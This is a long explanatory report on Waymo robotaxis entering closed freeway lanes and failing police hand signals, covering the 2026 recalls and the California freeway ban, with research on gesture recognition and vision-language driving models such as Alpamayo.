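Once the software recognises that a lane is closed, it must stop relying on the map for that stretch of road, because an exit or speed limit shown there may not apply either. The car then needs a permitted route, which may cross a solid line, follow the shoulder or use a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic. It can legally drive on the shoulder if the cones lead there, but not to pass a queue.

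A car has to decide earlier when a ramp is closed or traffic is diverted. Once it has passed a "ramp closed" sign, it may have no other way to go. In a city, a diversion can lead away from the planned route, and the car must either follow the arrows or find its own way round, in which case the next street may be closed too.

*Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* describes an earlier Waymo ride in Chandler, Arizona, in which the car could not handle lanes that a crew had closed with cones, and a remote worker then gave it wrong instructions. The writer expected occasional failures like this and objected mainly to how badly the car coped afterwards.

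### How a planner can choose a closed lane

A car may enter a closed lane even though its planner is working as designed. Suppose a lorry on its right starts moving into its lane on a freeway, and the lane on its left is closed off by a line of cones. If the car brakes and stays in its lane, it has a 10% chance of a crash. A crash carries a penalty of 1,000, so the expected penalty is 100. Moving left would avoid the lorry. Entering a closed lane also carries a penalty of 1,000, but the software assigns only a 5% probability to the lane being closed. The expected penalty for moving left is therefore 50, so the car drives between the cones.

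In general, the planner enters the lane when

$$p_{\text{closed}} \times C_{\text{closed}} < p_{\text{crash}} \times C_{\text{crash}}$$

where each $p$ is a probability and each $C$ a penalty. The car can go wrong because $p_{\text{closed}}$ is too low, meaning that it has not properly recognised the closure. It can also go wrong because $C_{\text{closed}}$ is too low, in which case it recognises the closure and drives in anyway. The table uses invented figures, with the expected penalty for staying in lane fixed at 100.

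| Probability that the lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Expected penalty for entering | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | Enters |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | Enters |
| 90% | 1,000 | 900 | Stays out |

The lorry in this example is typical of road works. Drivers squeeze together, brake and cut in where a lane ends, so hazards that force a car to leave its lane are most common where it must not enter the lane beside it.

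A developer could forbid the car to cross a line of cones, but the closed lane may be the only escape from a driver coming the wrong way. If the software were much quicker to assume a closure, the car would brake on the freeway for stray cones. A high penalty for entering a closed lane avoids both problems, but only if the software is good at recognising closures.

### The spring entries and the first recall

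*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the fullest account of the spring incidents. On 11 April, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a construction zone. Five more such entries followed on 19 April. All six involved closures that the road authorities had planned. A Waymo safety committee began reviewing the cases the next day and restricted freeway driving until the company had taken operational steps to keep better track of closures.

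On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached where the lanes "were kind of all merging". In a post that SFist (2026) reproduced, Slade wrote that the car hit cones, swerved round huge trucks, accelerated to highway speed and left behind the police who were chasing it.

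This is one frightened passenger's account, but Waymo's description of the defect also refers to cars driving "at speed" in construction zones. A car that has not detected a closure is unlikely to slow down, because the lane ahead is mostly empty and the map still shows the normal freeway speed limit.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel. Waymo gave two causes, joined by "and/or", which correspond to the first two rows of the table: "failing to recognize the construction zone" and "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It did not say how many cars made each mistake. Waymo said the cars in the Phoenix cases did not recognise the ramp signs, which points to the first cause. It cited both causes for the Bay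 Area cases.

The update improved the car's recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. A car that brakes hard from 25 mph stops in about 9 metres, compared with about 60 metres from 65 mph.

Waymo supplemented its driving software with operational changes to identify planned closures and keep cars out of them. It also gave remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered one anyway.

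Waymo began installing the update on 16 June. A day later, NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), still listed the remedy as under development. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software. *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return as news on 29 July, so it was probably gradual.

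### The autumn entries and the California order

Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, the company installed a further update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to its next recall report, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. That wording suggests the update worked at least partly by keeping cars away from closures. On 9 November, three more Waymos drove into freeway lanes that a crew had closed with cones. The closure was on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

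Two days later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from California's freeways. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to both of Waymo's permits, one for its public service and one for driverless testing. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the latest entries came after restrictions and corrective actions dating from the May incidents. The department also based its decision partly on an incident that same week in which a Waymo tried to get past a police roadblock on Interstate 280.

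The ban has no end date. Before Waymo can return, it must give the department enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

California's order applied only in that state, but Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other freeway markets, which Aguilar Prieto lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California suspension as the state's second halt to freeway rides in 2026. Including the restriction after the Phoenix entries, Waymo had limited freeway driving because of closures at least three times since April.

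On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 together with the recall over hand signals. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles and, unlike the earlier freeway recall, includes the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system as well as the fifth. Wilkins reports that the autumn entries involved both generations, so the weakness probably does not come from one set of sensors. Wilkins also quotes the recall report, which describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

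Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the company was still working on one. On 30 November, Rivers wrote that the only measure in place was keeping the cars off freeways.

### Did the June update work?

The autumn entries show that the June update did not fix the problem, but it may still have had some effect. Waymo's reports give dates for 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and for 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If freeway mileage grew by about half between the two periods, as Waymo's total mileage did, entries per freeway mile fell by a little under half.

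That estimate is very rough. Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage, which varied with the restrictions in force. Both periods begin and end with an entry, which makes the rates look higher than they would over a longer period. The spring total may be too low, because Waymo's June filing mentions "other events" without describing them. Published accounts of the recalls mention no entries between the return in late June and the end of September. The update may have worked well in the closures the cars met that summer, or the cars may have met few closures.

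The entries also came in clusters. Five of the Phoenix entries happened on one day, all seven of the dated Bay Area entries in May on another, and the three near Burlingame on a third. If the cars in each cluster met the same closure, the 13 spring entries amount to about three separate tests of the software, far too few to measure an improvement.

Self-driving cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same closure until somebody intervenes, so an error that looks rare per mile can send several cars past the same road crew in a single night. Human drivers also misread closures, but one driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

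Waymo told ABC News that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no injuries or collisions, and it reported none from the 11 autumn entries either. This is evidence in its favour. Ordinary collision avoidance gives some protection, because a car that fails to understand that a lane is closed can still detect a worker or a parked lorry as something to avoid.

Eleven entries cannot establish that the risk is low, however. If each entry independently had a probability $q$ of ending in a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 would be

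$$(1-q)^{11}$$

This falls to 5% when $q$ is about 24%. By the usual statistical standard, 11 entries without a collision are therefore compatible with any risk up to nearly one in four. The true risk is probably much lower, but 11 entries are too few to confirm that. Clusters weaken the evidence further, because three cars that pass the same crew within a short time are not three independent tests.

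Road workers are most at risk because they may step into a lane they believe is closed. If someone steps out from behind a lorry 30 metres ahead of a car doing 65 mph, the car reaches them in about a second and cannot stop in time, however well it detects pedestrians. It was therefore reasonable for the DMV to act before anyone was hurt.

A fair comparison with human drivers would require knowing how often they enter closed lanes per freeway mile, and no such figure seems to exist. About 900 people a year die in crashes in US work zones, nearly all of which involve human drivers, but that total is a poor guide to how often those drivers enter closed lanes.

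### Digital lists of road works

A car would not need to interpret every cone if the road authority sent it details of the closure beforehand. The US Department of Transportation supports a common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange. A feed in this format can list each work zone's position, start and end times and open lanes, and can indicate whether these details are verified or estimated. In California, crews also report to the state's Lane Closure System when they have set out a closure and when they have removed it.

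The Phoenix entries are the strongest argument for closure feeds. All six cars drove into planned closures, so an accurate list could have kept them off those ramps even if they misread every sign. The operational changes in June were meant to identify planned closures, though Waymo does not name its source of information in the filing. Cars entered closures again in October, and some of those closures may have been missing from Waymo's information. Even with a complete list, a car using the open lanes beside a closure would still have to read the cones to stay out of the closed lanes, unless the operator kept its cars off every stretch of freeway with road works.

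A feed is most useful as a second source of evidence, because its errors have different causes from those of a camera. Suppose a feed lists 80% of closed lanes and wrongly lists 1.6% of open ones. A listing is then 50 times as likely if the lane is closed as if it is open. Combining it with the car's own estimate by Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that the lane is closed:

| Car's estimate without the feed | If the feed lists a closure | If the feed lists nothing |
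|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 1% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 65% |

In the earlier example, with a penalty of 1,000 for entering a closed lane, the planner stayed out if the probability of a closure was above 10%. Without a feed, a car that had barely recognised the closure would therefore enter the lane, but a listing in the feed would keep it out. If the closure was one of the 20% missing from the feed, the car would assign an even higher probability to the lane being open. A car that had recognised the cones well would stay out in every case. Feeds can thus make up for weak recognition at listed closures, but they may make a car more likely to enter unlisted ones, unless the software ignores the absence of a listing.

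Many closures will always be missing from databases at first, because police or a road crew may close a lane within minutes of a crash or a burst water main, long before anyone enters the closure. Some newer arrow boards and cones transmit their position, which shortens the delay at sites that have them.

If a crew finishes early but the closure is still listed, the car takes an unnecessary detour of a few minutes. If the work overruns, the listing may expire while people are still in the lane. This is much more dangerous, so the software should not treat a scheduled end time as proof that the lane has reopened. It could wait until the crew reports that they have removed the closure, or until a car detects that the cones have gone.

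Operators can also build their own feed, so that a car that detects an unlisted closure can warn the rest of the fleet within seconds. This should help prevent clusters like those of 19 April and 18 May, but only if the first car recognises the closure or a person notices that it has driven into one. Otherwise, the next car will be running the same software and will get no warning.

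## Police officers and other people who direct traffic by hand

A police officer directing traffic can change the rules at a junction every few seconds, and US drivers must obey the officer even if the lights show something else. Flaggers at road works, school crossing guards and firefighters at an emergency can also stop traffic. A driverless car has to recognise these people, work out their instructions, and follow them until they change. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its fleet because its cars did not always do this.

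### What it takes to obey a person

A self-driving car must first identify the person directing traffic. After a football match, an officer may be one of fifty people on foot at a junction and partly hidden by a van. Perception software is good at detecting people, but if it labels them all "pedestrian", the planner will treat the officer only as someone to avoid hitting.

The car then has to judge whether the person has authority. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that human drivers go by uniforms, flashing lights, barricades and temporary signs. A police officer or firefighter in a high-visibility vest is easy to mistake for a construction worker, according to the labelling rules for *SearchAD* (2026), a collection of rare driving images. Systems that take instructions from their camera images are also known to be vulnerable to false signals.

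A self-driving car can sensibly stop for almost anyone who signals it to, but it needs strong evidence of authority before it obeys a signal to go. Stopping unnecessarily for a passer-by delays the car by a few seconds, and the passer-by may have noticed a hazard such as a fallen power line. If the car drives through a red light because a passer-by waved it on, it may hit cross traffic.

Next, the car has to read the gesture and decide whether it is meant for this car. An officer may hold one driver back with the left hand while waving another through with the right. The direction of the officer's face and chest helps show which signal is meant for which driver. Sound may also help, since officers often whistle or shout to get a driver's attention. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) proposes using microphones alongside the cameras for this kind of scene.

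An officer's hand signal has to override the traffic light. If the car's software rejects any path through a red light, it needs an exception that applies only while an officer is directing traffic. Some orders may also conflict with the car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. Hogan asks what happens if police send a robotaxi onto a freeway it is not allowed to use.

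If the five steps were independent, the chance of getting all of them right would be the product of their probabilities:

$$P = p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{authority}} \times p_{\text{gesture}} \times p_{\text{addressee}} \times p_{\text{override}}$$

If each step succeeded 95% of the time, the car would obey correctly only 77% of the time. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. In practice the steps are linked, and other clues can make up for a weak one. For example, if cross traffic has stopped and the cars in front are moving through the red light, the officer is probably waving this lane through.

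### Reading a gesture from body positions

Many research systems represent the officer as a moving stick figure. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes one for the eight official gestures of Chinese traffic police. Existing software first locates points on the officer's body in every video frame, and the system keeps 17 of them, including the shoulders, elbows and wrists. For each point in each frame, it records five numbers: the point's horizontal and vertical positions in the image, the change in each since the previous frame, and the software's confidence that it has located the point correctly. The system measures positions relative to the torso and divides them by the torso's size, so that an officer looks much the same at 10 metres as at 30.

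A neural network then combines the joints, giving less weight to uncertain ones. This weighting matters most for the wrists and elbows, which convey most of a gesture's meaning and are the first joints to be lost to blur or distance. A further stage tracks the movement over the last 32 frames, about 2.1 seconds. The network gives a probability for each of the eight commands and for "no gesture". If no probability exceeds 51%, the system gives no answer.

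On test videos, the network classified 93.3% of moments correctly. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because an officer is making no gesture for more than half of the footage, and a program that always answered "no gesture" would score 56.6%. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "stop" answers that were right, for example) with recall (the share of real stop signals that the system caught):

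$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The score averaged 91.7% across all nine classes. The system took an average of 0.15 seconds to recognise a new command, not counting the time needed to locate the joints or the car's reaction time.

"Stop" had the lowest score, with a precision of 81%, a recall of 91% and an F1 of 86%. The network read 8.5% of stop signals as no gesture. Li and colleagues consider this less harmful than reading "stop" as "forward", and they trained the network with an extra penalty for the second kind of error. At a green light, however, both errors have the same effect, because a car that detects no gesture will drive on. Some of the misses were probably short delays, since they tended to occur as the officer moved into or out of the signal.

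Officers often direct traffic at night, and in a small test with artificially darkened video, the average F1 score fell to 81%.

Training data are also scarce. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, found only one public dataset of police gestures. It has 21 videos, some filmed indoors, of people imitating Chinese police signals. Its labels start later than the gestures do, which can teach a network to respond late. *Gesture Matters* (2026) describes a similar shortage of data on gestures by ordinary pedestrians. Results on formal Chinese signals may not apply to American officers, who often improvise.

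### Reading a gesture from video

A vision-language model can process video directly, without a fixed list of joints or commands, so in principle it could interpret an improvised gesture it has never been trained on. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three models small enough to run on a computer without an internet connection. They filmed one actor making eight signals against a white wall, one or two metres from the camera, and split the clips into eight-frame pieces, each about a quarter of a second long.

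The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. One model answered "stop" for 56 of the 62 pieces, and another answered "hail", as in hailing a taxi, for 53. The best model confused "reverse" with "stop" because both involve raised palms and differ only in movement. Classifications based on descriptions written by licensed drivers scored only 0.70, so a quarter of a second was often too short for people as well.

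This was a very small test of models that are now well out of date, and today's best models would very probably do better. A car can also name a gesture correctly and still respond wrongly, which is a more lasting problem. *SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) distinguished these two abilities. It paired each of 600 photographs of six hand gestures with eight written settings, such as a lane with moving traffic or a hospital ward. The model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses, from stopping at once to checking with a person.

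GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, named 98.4% of the gestures correctly but chose the right response only 53.3% of the time. A program that ignored the photographs and always gave the most common answer for each setting would have scored 58.3%. Telling the models which gesture it was raised their accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, so poor recognition explained few of their errors. GPT-4o also erred mostly on the dangerous side. In 20.4% of cases it recognised the gesture but failed to intervene when it should have, compared with 2.9% where it intervened needlessly.

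The answers that Kim and colleagues counted as correct depend on only 48 judgements, one for each pair of gesture and setting, and people could reasonably dispute some of them. A still photograph also leaves out movement, and a sentence about the setting conveys much less than a real street does. The test is better evidence that a system can have one of the two abilities without the other than it is of how well a car would do at a junction.

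### The recall over manually controlled junctions

Claims Journal reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. According to Rivers, the defect was that cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that an officer stopped the car at a junction, the car lost sight of the officer, and it drove on as if the order no longer applied.

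A 12-metre bus crossing in front of a self-driving car at 10 mph blocks its view of a given point for about 2.7 seconds. The network that Li and colleagues built bases each answer on only the last 2.1 seconds, so by the time the bus had passed, the network would have no record of the officer's raised hand. Waymo's software is different and its design is not public, but any system needs a way to remember an order after the person who gave it is out of view.

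"No gesture" can mean that the officer is visible with both arms down, or that the officer is hidden. If the officer is hidden, the car has no new information and should keep waiting. It cannot wait for ever, though, because the officer may have left while the view was blocked. The car would have better evidence that the order to stop had ended if it could see that the officer had gone, or if other cars in the same lane started to move.

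NHTSA has a crash report from May 2026 that resembles the recall case, though nothing published connects the two. A Waymo in Austin stopped at a junction where police officers were directing traffic. It entered after the cross traffic had cleared and collided with a car coming from the side. The report gives a speed of 8 mph and lists property damage but no injuries. A gap in cross traffic is a good reason to go at an all-way stop, but when an officer is directing traffic, it may only mean that the officer is about to release another lane.

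Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The company has said the update improves how the cars respond to police and other emergency personnel at junctions, but how the software changed is not publicly known. It is too early to tell whether the update worked. An earlier update was meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, but they continued to do so afterwards.

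### The traffic break on Interstate 280

A traffic break is a police manoeuvre for clearing a hazard from a freeway. One or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, holding traffic behind them so that officers further ahead can work on an empty road. Nobody makes a hand signal, so drivers who have never met a traffic break have to infer that they should stay back from the way the police cars move. The first one Hogan came across confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police.

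Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes what a driverless Waymo did in the same situation. The California Highway Patrol was holding traffic on northbound Interstate 280, near John Daly Boulevard just south of San Francisco, while officers cleared debris. The Waymo approached the stopped cars, edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. One patrol car swerved into the gap to block it, and the Waymo went back to waiting in its lane. Rivers adds that the Waymo had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

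Potter dates the incident to Friday 6 November. Rivers places it a day after three Waymos entered a construction zone, which would make it 10 November if those were the three near Burlingame. In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Barmann (2026) also puts it in the week of 10 November and presents it as the reason for California's freeway order, although the state mainly cited construction zones.

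Each step in obeying a person has a counterpart here, and the car could have failed at any of them.

| Step | Clue for a human driver | How the car could have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find who is directing traffic | Patrol cars are blocking the lanes | The software expected a person on foot |
| Judge their authority | Police markings and flashing lights | It labelled the patrol cars as ordinary vehicles |
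| Read the signal | The police are holding every lane, and the road beyond is empty | It treated each patrol car as a separate obstacle with a usable gap beside it |
| Decide whom the signal is for | All the other drivers are waiting, though there is room to pass | It assumed that the police were dealing with a crash or another driver |
| Let the signal override normal rules | A free lane is no longer free to use | It recognised the order but gave it too little weight |

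The Waymo steered for the space beside the patrol cars, so it more likely misunderstood what they were doing than failed to detect them. When police have stopped at a crash or to deal with another driver, California law requires passing drivers to move over a lane if they safely can, or otherwise to slow down. A car that applied this rule to a traffic break would look for a way past the patrol cars. An empty road ahead might even make passing seem safer, although it is a sign that the police are keeping the road clear.

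This is a guess, because nobody outside Waymo appears to know how the software classified the scene. It is also not publicly known whether the car asked for remote assistance, whether a remote worker suggested the path, or whether Waymo counts this among the eight closed-lane incidents it reported up to 6 November.

Developers should probably add traffic breaks to the situations that the software recognises, but that would not help with other police manoeuvres missing from the list. A broader rule might be never to pass a police car with flashing lights if it is blocking a lane and nobody else is passing it. But when the police want traffic to move past a crash, the car at the front of the queue has no one ahead to copy, so it would still need to infer why the police had stopped.

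### Police scenes

In early December 2025, a Waymo carrying passengers turned through a junction in downtown Los Angeles where police were confronting a suspect who was lying on the ground. The officers were busy with the suspect and had little attention for traffic, but a human driver would have known to stay away without a hand signal.

A driverless car can also seem to defy police when it is doing something sensible. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a car for driving at night without headlights. It belonged to Cruise, a driverless taxi company that has since closed. Tandon and colleagues recount that the car stopped, moved forward again after the officer walked away, and then stopped a second time with its hazard lights on. Cruise said that the car had moved to a safer place to stop, as intended, which a human driver could have explained to the officer.

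The same survey lists more serious complaints from a 2024 California legislative hearing, where speakers described driverless cars driving through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. In March 2026, a car stopped in the path of an ambulance after a shooting in Austin. Tandon and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate failures and warn that reporting is inconsistent, so their list cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

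Driverless cars sometimes follow officers' directions correctly. In 2019, Waymo released a video of one of its cars obeying an officer at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had lost power. Tandon and colleagues also cite a review by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, which found that some commercial robotaxis can respond to the gestures of traffic police. However, Waymo chose the video itself, and a review of this kind doesn't measure how reliably the cars respond. The share of police-controlled junctions that the cars pass through without a mistake would be a useful figure, but no operator publishes it.

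### How police and fire services can reach the cars

If a car does not respond correctly to an officer's gestures, the officer can try to reach the company. Waymo has a telephone line for emergency services, publishes a guide for them and trains police and fire crews to deal with its cars. Officers can also move a car themselves, as they did in Austin when several Waymos stopped in awkward places during a storm. They could not do this with a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel.

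California requires some of these channels. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements took effect in July 2026, requires operators of driverless cars to keep an emergency line open to responders and fit each car with a two-way voice link. State rules give the operator 30 seconds to answer a call. Police can also send the company a formal notice of a driverless car's traffic violation, since there is no driver to ticket.

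The law also lets emergency officials send an operator an electronic order that marks out an area. Within two minutes, the operator must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The cars don't need to understand the scene, so these orders are well suited to a large fire or a long police operation. They are less useful in the first moments of an emergency, because a car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, and one already nearby could reach the scene before the order takes effect.

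An order of this kind would probably not have helped on Interstate 280 either. A traffic break moves along the road and is often over in minutes, and the Waymo was already in the held traffic, where the right response was to stay. The officers had only their patrol cars to stop the car with, and the Highway Patrol told reporters that it had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

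## Vision-language models that reason about a scene

A driver who has never seen a traffic break can still work out what the patrol cars are doing, because the driver knows what police do and why they might want an empty road. Most of that knowledge comes from outside driving. A network trained only on driving recordings has to learn it from the examples in those recordings, and many unusual situations never appear in them.

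Developers add vision-language models to self-driving systems because the models' very large training sets include photographs and descriptions of flares, parades and burst water mains. Such a model may connect a row of flares with a crash ahead even if its driving data contains no flares.

Waymo's researchers argued in *EMMA* (2024), a paper on an early research model, that "world knowledge" from the internet could help in rare scenes that driving data do not cover. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher described showing a rare road scene to Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which identified the whole situation and even a distant petrol station. The chipmaker NVIDIA made a similar case in January 2026 when it launched Alpamayo, a family of driving models that reason in words. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of the field, also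 considers such models promising for rare and ambiguous scenes. ("Vision-language-action" means that the model outputs a driving path as well as text.)

Besides describing a photograph correctly, the car has to turn the description into a safe path while it is moving.

### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by NVIDIA, explains each step of one such model. The version in its main experiments takes input from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, along with a record of the car's recent movement and, optionally, a route instruction.

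The first step turns each image into visual tokens. A token is the unit that a language model works with, usually a word or part of a word. A visual token is a list of numbers that describes one small square of the image. An image of 448 by 280 pixels, cut into squares 28 pixels wide, gives a grid of 16 by 10, or 160 tokens.

A language model then reads these tokens and writes about 40 tokens of reasoning. In one construction scene, it wrote that the car was "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers".

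The last step produces the path. A separate network starts with random numbers and improves them over a few rounds:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta \, v(a_t, \text{scene}, \text{reasoning})$$

Here $a_t$ is the unfinished plan at stage $t$, $v$ is the correction the network calculates, and $\delta$ is the step size, which is 0.2 if there are five steps. The finished plan has 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second, giving the car's acceleration and how sharply its path curves. Ordinary equations of motion convert these into positions over the next 6.4 seconds.

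The whole process can be written as a product of two probabilities:

$$p(\text{reasoning}, \text{path} \mid \text{scene}) = p(\text{reasoning} \mid \text{scene}) \times p(\text{path} \mid \text{reasoning}, \text{scene})$$

The second factor includes the scene as well as the reasoning, so the path can depend on the text, directly on the images, or on both. The design does not force the car to do what the text describes.

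NVIDIA trained the model to reason using 700,000 labelled video segments. For each segment, a person or an automatic labeller chose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from fixed lists, such as yielding or changing lanes. The labeller then recorded only causes that were visible before the decision. Without that rule, a label might attribute braking to a child who appeared only after the decision, and the model would learn to explain decisions by events that had not yet happened.

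### Fast and slow networks

Waymo describes a design that divides the work between a fast network and a slow one. The fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports quick reactions. The slow network is a vision-language model that interprets camera images, trained using Gemini and then on Waymo's own driving data. Both feed a third network, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. In the burning-vehicle example from the first section, the fast network detects a clear lane, but the slow one adds a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Slides that Waymo presented at the 2026 MLSys conference list rationales and text among the slow network's outputs.

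This division makes sense because some facts about a scene go out of date much faster than others. A cyclist can move several metres in a second, while a street that police have closed will probably stay closed for minutes. If the slow network takes one second to respond, a car travelling at 25 mph covers 11 metres in that time. A warning about a fire 100 metres ahead would still be useful, but a warning about a child 10 metres ahead would come too late, so the fast network has to handle the child by itself.

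The two networks may also produce conflicting outputs. During the traffic break on Interstate 280, the fast network could have found a usable gap beside the patrol cars while the slow one detected that the police were holding traffic. The car would have headed for the gap if the third network gave too little weight to the slow one's signal. Waymo has not said whether this happened, but it would be the same kind of error as setting too low a penalty for entering a closed lane.

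Waymo first trains models that are too big to run in a car. It then uses them as "teachers" for smaller "student" models, which learn to reproduce the teachers' outputs, a method called distillation. Because a student has less capacity, it may keep what is useful every day but lose rarer knowledge, such as what a flare means. Waymo says that its students retain the teachers' superior performance, but it has not published a comparison of teachers and students on rare scenes.

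### The time that reasoning takes

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to turn images into a path, compared with 29 milliseconds for a version that generates no reasoning. The difference is the time it takes to generate 40 tokens of text, at 1.75 milliseconds each. Generating text is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and each token has to pass through the entire language network. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that this network has 36 layers in the released Alpamayo 1.

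At 65 mph, a car travels 0.8 metres in 29 milliseconds and 2.9 metres in 99 milliseconds. The extra 2 metres would seldom decide whether it crashes. Brevity matters, though, because a model that wrote 400 tokens at the same rate would take 0.7 seconds, and the car would travel 20 metres in that time.

NVIDIA measured these times on a workstation graphics card. The newer Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer, according to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). That is slower than the 100 milliseconds the earlier paper gave as a typical requirement, but several times faster than a person reacts.

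Alpamayo 2 Edge also saves time by writing reasoning only when it is needed. This works well on an empty road. In an unusual scene, however, the model first has to detect that something is unusual. If it doesn't, it will skip the reasoning when it might have helped.

### Systems on public roads

Waymo's taxis are the clearest example of passenger-carrying driverless cars that use a vision-language model. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, based partly on a conversation with Waymo's co-chief executive, reports that a single foundation model, trained end to end, controls the commercial fleet. Tesla's and Wayve's end-to-end networks could produce a path without using language, so their design does not show that either company's cars reason in words. Wayve did test LINGO-2, a model that generates commentary on its own driving, on public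 roads in 2024.

NVIDIA drove a test vehicle with Alpamayo-R1 through city streets and reported that nobody had to intervene, but it did not say how far the vehicle drove. Most published results come from recordings and simulation. NVIDIA releases the Alpamayo models for other developers to adapt. Waymo's EMMA was a research project and never drove the company's taxis, but Waymo's current design adopts its central idea of starting from Gemini.

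### Does written reasoning improve the driving?

NVIDIA's own comparison gives the most direct evidence. The team trained three versions of a small model on the same clips. One learned only to produce paths, another also learned to name the manoeuvre, and the third learned to write full reasoning. The team scored them by minimum average displacement error, which is the average distance between the path the human driver took over about six seconds and the closest of the model's six predicted paths for that scene.

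| What the model produces | Error in ordinary scenes | Error in difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Name of the manoeuvre, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Full reasoning, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Reasoning reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and nearly 13% in difficult ones, which fits the argument that it helps most where driving data are scarce. But just over half of the gain in difficult scenes came from naming the manoeuvre alone. Explaining why the car should move over reduced the error by another 6 centimetres.

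NVIDIA then let the first and third versions control a simulated car in 75 demanding 20-second scenes. The car left the road in about 13 scenes (17%) without reasoning and about 8 (11%) with it. Given the reported uncertainties of 3 and 2 percentage points, this improvement is probably real. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a change too small to mean much. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test could not measure how well the car dealt with people who respond to its movements.

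A much simpler model has since outscored both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the same simulator. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes the model, a driving network with no language model and 68 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters, about 150 times as many. KE:SAI's network uses the current front-camera image, another from a second earlier, the car's speed and sometimes a few points along the route. The research group trained it in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, while NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of driving.

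This shows that a system can score well in that simulator without reasoning, but not that reasoning is useless, because the models differ in almost every other respect too. KE:SAI's training data included about 7 hours of scenes made for the simulator, which may have helped its network get used to artificial images. Its score may also come from steering well and keeping a safe distance, which matter in every scene, while knowledge of flares or police tactics would matter in only a few.

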